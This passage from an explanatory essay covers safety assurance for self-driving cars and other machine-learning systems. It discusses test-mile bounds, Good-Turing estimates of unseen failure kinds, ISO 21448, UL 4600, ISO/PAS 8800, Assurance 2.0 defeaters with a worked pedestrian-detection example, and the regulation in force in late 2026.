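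The bound's assumptions matter more. They are that miles are independent of one another, that the test miles resemble the miles in use, and that the car stays the same. Developers change the software all the time, and an update can introduce an error, as Waymo's release of August 2025 did. Miles driven before an update are weaker evidence about the updated car, and on a strict reading each update restarts the count. A large commercial fleet can eventually drive hundreds of millions of miles, but other road users are part of the test while it does.

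### Estimating how many surprises are still to come

A clean record also reveals nothing about which kinds of failure remain. For that, engineers can use an estimate that Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed during their wartime codebreaking. (Good later proved the theorem about free observations.) Suppose a company logs 1,000 surprises, meaning situations that its cars' software was not prepared for, and sorts them into kinds. If $N_1$ of the $n$ surprises are the only one of their kind, the Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is

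$$\frac{N_1}{n} = \frac{120}{1{,}000} = 12\%$$

when 120 kinds have turned up exactly once.

The reason is that if a randomly chosen log entry had come last, it would have had a 120 in 1,000 chance of being the first of its kind. If the order of the surprises carries no information, the real next surprise has almost the same chance.

If the cars meet one surprise every 1,000 miles, they will meet a new kind about every 8,300 miles. If the engineers perfectly repair every kind in the log, they will prevent 88% of future surprises. In a less favourable case, with 10,000 equally common kinds of surprise, about 900 of the 1,000 entries would be the only one of their kind, and repairing everything in the log would prevent only about 10% of future surprises. A company that fixes each problem as it appears can make fast progress in the first case and almost none in the second. The number of kinds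 that appear only once in the log helps to distinguish the two cases.

The estimate assumes that surprises are independent draws from a source that does not change, but Waymo's two collisions with the same towed pickup were not independent. The estimate also rises when people sort the log into finer categories. At Cruise, "another driver threw a pedestrian into our path" would probably have been the only entry of its kind, while "someone was low on the ground in front of the car" might have matched earlier entries. The log also omits errors that nobody notices. Finally, the 12% is a share of surprises and does not measure their severity, so those surprises could involve plastic bags or children.

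### ISO 21448 and its four groups of scenarios

Older safety standards, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles, deal mainly with faults like a failed sensor or a software bug. ISO 21448, published in 2022, complements them. The National Academies explain that it covers systems that work as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities, as well as foreseeable misuse. Cruise's crash in San Francisco falls under ISO 21448 because nothing in the car had broken down.

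The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developers know them and whether the system's behaviour in them is hazardous. The examples are this author's.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | a pedestrian on a marked crosswalk in daylight | a flooded road that the car may not be able to cross |
| Unknown | an escaped ostrich, for which the car would brake as for any obstacle | a pickup towed backwards, before December 2023 |

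A hazardous scenario contains a triggering condition, which sets off the dangerous behaviour by exposing a weakness in the system. The weakness can be a performance limit, such as a camera that can't cope with low sun, or a gap in the specification, where the designers never stated what the system should do. *Introducing The ML FMEA*, a paper by the self-driving truck developer Torc, treats the search for such weaknesses as the part of the standard that bears on machine learning. For the towed pickup, the triggering condition was the lasting mismatch between the two trucks' orientations, and the weakness was in how the software predicted motion.

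Analysis and testing shrink the two hazardous groups in different ways. In the analysis, engineers work out which conditions would make each sensor and algorithm perform badly and what the vehicle would then do. This adds scenarios to the known hazardous group. They then improve the design or narrow the operational design domain, and test each scenario until they can move it to the known non-hazardous group.

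Engineers can't write a test for a specific scenario they don't know about, so they have to look for unknown scenarios by driving in varied places, randomising simulations and watching the vehicles in service. Once they discover a scenario, it belongs to the known group and the first procedure applies. The pickup scenario became known on 11 December 2023, and according to Waymo, the update a few weeks later made it harmless.

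Engineers can estimate the risk from known hazardous scenarios by multiplying how often each one occurs by how often the vehicle fails in it. For unknown scenarios they have only indirect evidence, such as the $3/n$ bound or how often new kinds of surprise still appear.

Who knows about a scenario also matters. Uber's operators routinely met jaywalkers, but the software had no goal of crossing mid-block that it could assign to a pedestrian. For the purposes of the standard, a scenario is usefully known only once someone has recorded it where designers and testers will use it.

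### What UL 4600 and ISO/PAS 8800 add

UL 4600 is an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Koopman, whose analysis of the Cruise crash appeared earlier, led the writing of its first version. The standard requires a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The safety case has to address long lists of hazards and mistakes contained in the standard. From these lists, engineers can learn facts that another company discovered through a failure and that they would not have thought of themselves. An independent assessor has to check the safety case, but the standard sets no pass mark and prescribes no particular tests.

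The standard also connects the safety case to data from vehicles in service through safety performance indicators, which measure whether a particular claim still holds. If a company claims that its cars lose track of a nearby pedestrian at most once in 100,000 encounters, and the fleet's data show five times that rate, the claim is false and the company has to respond even if nobody has been hurt. Cruise's managers relied on the fleet's overall safety record when they kept their cars on the road after the crash, but a record of injuries can reveal a weakness only after it has injured someone.

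ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components in road vehicles. (ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard.) It defines a separate life cycle for data, in which engineers specify, check and maintain a dataset much as they would software. It also calls for an argument that the AI component is safe enough, and for monitoring after release in case the world or the data change.

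Engineers have begun to use it outside cars. A white paper from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS applies its machine-learning life cycle to a system that detects people in factories. ISO's guidance for factories, *Safety of machinery* (2021), explains how to include machine learning in a risk assessment but excludes safety-related sensors and control parts that use AI. These would include a detector that stops a vehicle for people.

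### How a factory vehicle's model can lose facts

Pereira and Thomas (2020), in *Challenges of Machine Learning Applied to Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, examined the hazards that can arise at each stage of building a learned model. Their example is an autonomous vehicle that transports goods around a shop floor. The hazards in the table come from their paper, but the lost facts are invented examples for a similar vehicle that has to stop for people.

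| Stage | Hazard | Fact lost |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | incomplete definition of the data | nobody lists crouching workers among the people to detect |
| Data | samples from one source, useful samples removed | all recordings come from the day shift, and the clean-up deletes blurred images, many of them of people hurrying |
| Model development | unsuitable performance measure | missing a person lowers the score no more than missing a pallet |
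| Testing | too few scenarios | all test images come from one hall, so nobody sees how the model copes with the others |
| Deployment | changed environment | the workers switch from yellow vests to grey, and the model had relied on yellow |

The omission in the first row is the hardest to notice later because the other stages follow the requirements. The data team collects no images of crouching workers, the testers have no reason to request them, and the model can score 99.9% on its tests and pass. Pereira and Thomas acknowledge that people can hardly list every varying condition when writing the requirements.

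*Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) describes a partial remedy, which is to verify the model on data produced independently of the training data. The verification data can include deliberately chosen difficult cases. This would probably expose the missing night shift. It would not expose the missing crouching workers if both teams used the same list, but a person who works on the shop floor might notice the omission.

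A model that keeps learning during operation can lose facts it once had. Pereira and Thomas give the example of a self-driving vehicle that was trained on a balanced dataset but then operates only in the dark and keeps learning. It may get better at driving in the dark and worse at driving by day.

### Searching for reasons why the argument is wrong

People who write a safety case usually want it to succeed, so they are prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to read information as support for what they already believe. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes a method that makes the search for objections part of the case.

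Bloomfield and Rushby call a reason to doubt a safety case a defeater. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence doesn't adequately support the claim, for example because engineers tested an earlier version of the software. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a crash. The team has to show that each defeater is mistaken, change the system or the argument so that it no longer applies, or consciously accept what remains of it as a residual doubt. The team accepts the main claim only when no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the indefeasibility criterion.

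They also want each step of reasoning to be deductive wherever possible. "We have dealt with collisions, fire and electric shock, so the vehicle is safe" is an inductive step, which a fourth hazard would overturn. Adding the premise "these are all the hazards" makes the step deductive. The uncertainty remains, but it is now in a stated premise that a reviewer can challenge and that needs its own evidence, which will still be inductive.

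Evidence for a claim should also be less likely if the claim is false. Write $p$ for the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, and $q$ for the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. One popular measure of the evidence's weight, which Bloomfield and Rushby apply in an example, is

$$\frac{p-q}{p+q}.$$

Suppose a good result in daylight is offered as evidence that a detector works at night. If the probability of this result is 0.9 for a detector that works at night and 0.8 for one that doesn't, the evidence has a weight of only 0.06. A good result at night, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, has a weight of 0.8. In most cases they advise against putting numbers on these probabilities and suggest rough grades such as low, medium and high. The comparison is useful even without figures, because people have to consider whether a bad system would have passed the same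 test.

A safety case can be weak even when each of its many claims is well supported. If a conclusion needs 20 independent claims and each is 99% likely to be true, the probability that all of them are true is only 82%.

### A short argument about pedestrian detection

Translating a safety goal into a requirement on a model is a separate task. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* gives the goal of identifying every stop sign in time for a comfortable stop, but this goal does not directly define how a model has to perform. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) cites a complete published safety case for SMIRK, a learned system that brakes for pedestrians in an emergency. The following argument is much shorter and is invented for a car that drives at up to 30 mph on city streets.

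1. From 30 mph, the car can stop within 20 m. The evidence is a series of brake tests.
2. The detector reports at least 99.9% of pedestrians who are on the road 30 m ahead. In 10,000 recorded encounters it was late 4 times, which gives a 95% upper bound of 0.09% on the rate of late detections.
3. The recorded encounters are representative of those the car will have.

The engineers conclude that the car detects at least 99.9% of pedestrians on the road ahead early enough to stop.

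A reviewer asks how the engineers knew where the pedestrians were in the recordings. People had marked them by looking at the camera images. If someone in dark clothes on an unlit street was invisible in the image, nobody marked that person, and the test didn't count it as an error when the detector missed them. This is an undercutting defeater for the third claim. Pedestrians missing from the camera images were also missing from the test's labels, so more recordings of the same kind would have made the engineers more confident without revealing these misses.

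To answer it, they record another 10,000 encounters, this time with a thermal camera as well. The detector is late in 64 of them (0.64%), and in 60 of those the pedestrian is visible only in the thermal image, nearly always on an unlit street. This confirms the defeater and refutes the claim, so the engineers have to change the system. They restrict the car to lit streets. Because they chose this restriction after studying the previous encounters, they test it on 10,000 new ones, again with the thermal camera. The detector is late 3 times, and the upper bound is now 0.08%. The revised claim covers only lit streets, but it is much better supported than the original.

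A second reviewer brings up the Tempe crash. Uber's radar detected Herzberg 107 m away, so the car would have satisfied a claim about early detection, but it still hit her. To show that the car stops, and not just that it detects early enough to stop, the engineers need a fourth claim, that the planning software brakes for whatever the detector reports. This claim needs its own evidence and has its own defeaters.

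One doubt remains about people who step out from behind a parked van 10 m ahead. The company can make the car slow down beside parked vans, or record this as a residual doubt and justify accepting it.

### Can anyone answer a defeater nobody has thought of?

The second reviewer knew about Tempe, but a team can't answer a defeater that nobody thinks of, which is the obvious objection to the method. Rushby (2017), in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance*, introduces the problem with an example from Bertrand Russell. Alice looks at a stopped clock that reads two o'clock and believes that it is two, which happens to be true. She has a reason for her belief, but learning that the clock had stopped would remove that reason.

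Ideally, no undiscovered fact would change a justified belief in a safety claim. But in *The Indefeasibility Criterion for Assurance Cases* (2020), Rushby concedes that full knowledge would require omniscience and that well-justified belief is the best people can achieve. His earlier slides require only that people cannot imagine new evidence that would change the belief. A critic can reply that this tests the team's imagination as much as the machine, because engineers who never think of a pedestrian under the car could honestly report no remaining doubts.

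Bloomfield and Rushby suggest having a different team write a countercase, an argument that the system is *not* safe. This team has an easier task, since a single strong defeater is enough, and it may raise objections that the first team missed because it has a different viewpoint. Because the safety case records which doubts people considered, an outsider can also see which ones are missing.

Comparing the defeaters found by two independent teams gives a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose one team finds 40 and the other 30, with 20 in common. The second team found half of the first team's defeaters, so if it finds half of all defeaters, there are about 60 in total. Together the teams found 50, which leaves about 10. This is an old method for estimating animal populations, and here it underestimates the number missed because both teams tend to find the obvious defeaters and miss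 the obscure ones.

Other ways of measuring confidence are no more reassuring. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a method that reports how many of the identified defeaters the team has resolved, such as 9 out of 10, but doesn't define how much resolving each one raises confidence. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) found that Assurance 2.0 leaves practitioners to set the thresholds for accepting evidence. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles based on Assurance 2.0* (Chen, 2025) lists measuring confidence, residual doubts and handling defeaters in practice among the method's limitations.

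The reply to the objection therefore justifies searching for defeaters, but not assuming that a finished case rules out surprises. A case that meets the criterion shows that competent people looked hard and ran out of credible doubts, which makes it much more useful than a case in which nobody looked. To catch the defeaters they missed, the company still depends on runtime monitors and field data, and it has to be willing to reopen the case when either reveals something new.

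### What is binding in late 2026

ISO 21448, UL 4600 (third edition, 2023) and ISO/PAS 8800 are voluntary, so their publication alone creates no legal duty to follow them. A standard can become binding if a company agrees in a contract to follow it or if a law refers to it, and a court may treat a standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal safety standards, which were written mainly for conventional vehicles. They must report and remedy safety defects, which is why Waymo filed its recalls. NHTSA also requires reports of certain crashes involving automated vehicles. None of these rules requires manufacturers to follow UL 4600 or have a safety case. The European Union goes further by requiring manufacturers, under a 2022 regulation, to get approval before they can sell fully automated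 vehicles. The authorities examine the manufacturer's safety concept and how it manages safety.

Aircraft also need approval before they enter service. Regulators accept DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, as one way to show that software meets the binding airworthiness rules. It relies on tracing each requirement to the code, which is difficult for a neural network because no particular weight corresponds to a requirement. The European aviation regulator, EASA, issued a concept paper on machine learning in 2024 and proposed more formal guidance in November 2025. The American regulator, the FAA, published a roadmap for assuring AI in 2024. Neither the concept paper nor the roadmap is binding, and neither replaces the duty to show that the aircraft is airworthy.

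The EU's AI Act will require providers of "high-risk" AI systems to manage risks, keep records, enable human oversight and monitor their systems after sale. Their data must be relevant and sufficiently representative, and they must identify gaps in it that would prevent compliance, which is close to a legal duty to look for missing facts. Most of these requirements were due to apply in August 2026 or August 2027. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

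The earlier date applies to uses that the Act itself lists, including safety components in road traffic management and in the supply of water, gas and electricity. The later date applies to AI in products, such as lifts, that already fall under certain EU safety laws. Cars and civil aircraft remain mainly under their own sectors' laws, which the EU is supposed to adapt to the Act's requirements over time. So in late 2026, a developer of a self-driving car in Europe has binding duties under vehicle law, but not under the AI Act's high-risk rules.

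### Do the standards reduce accidents?

No published study seems to compare the accident rates of machines developed under ISO 21448, UL 4600 or ISO/PAS 8800 with those of similar machines developed without them. Such a comparison would be hard because few driverless fleets exist, companies that adopt a standard probably differ from others in further ways, and the $3/n$ bound means that each fleet must drive an enormous distance before its rate of serious crashes is known. We can't tell from Waymo's low crash rates whether the standards reduce accidents, because nobody has run a comparable fleet without Waymo's safety methods.

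Aviation offers the most encouraging indirect evidence. The National Academies cite a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights for commercial jets in 2022. At that rate, someone who flew every day would have a fatal accident about once in 25,000 years. They credit rigorous engineering for such results, but pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation also improved over the same decades, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the standards.

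It also comes from aircraft with critical software that people wrote line by line. Perez Cerrolaza (2023) notes that established safety standards did not recommend any AI techniques for safety-critical systems. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have reason to defend safety cases, write that these have served traditional systems well, but report seeing them flounder with autonomous systems driven by machine learning.
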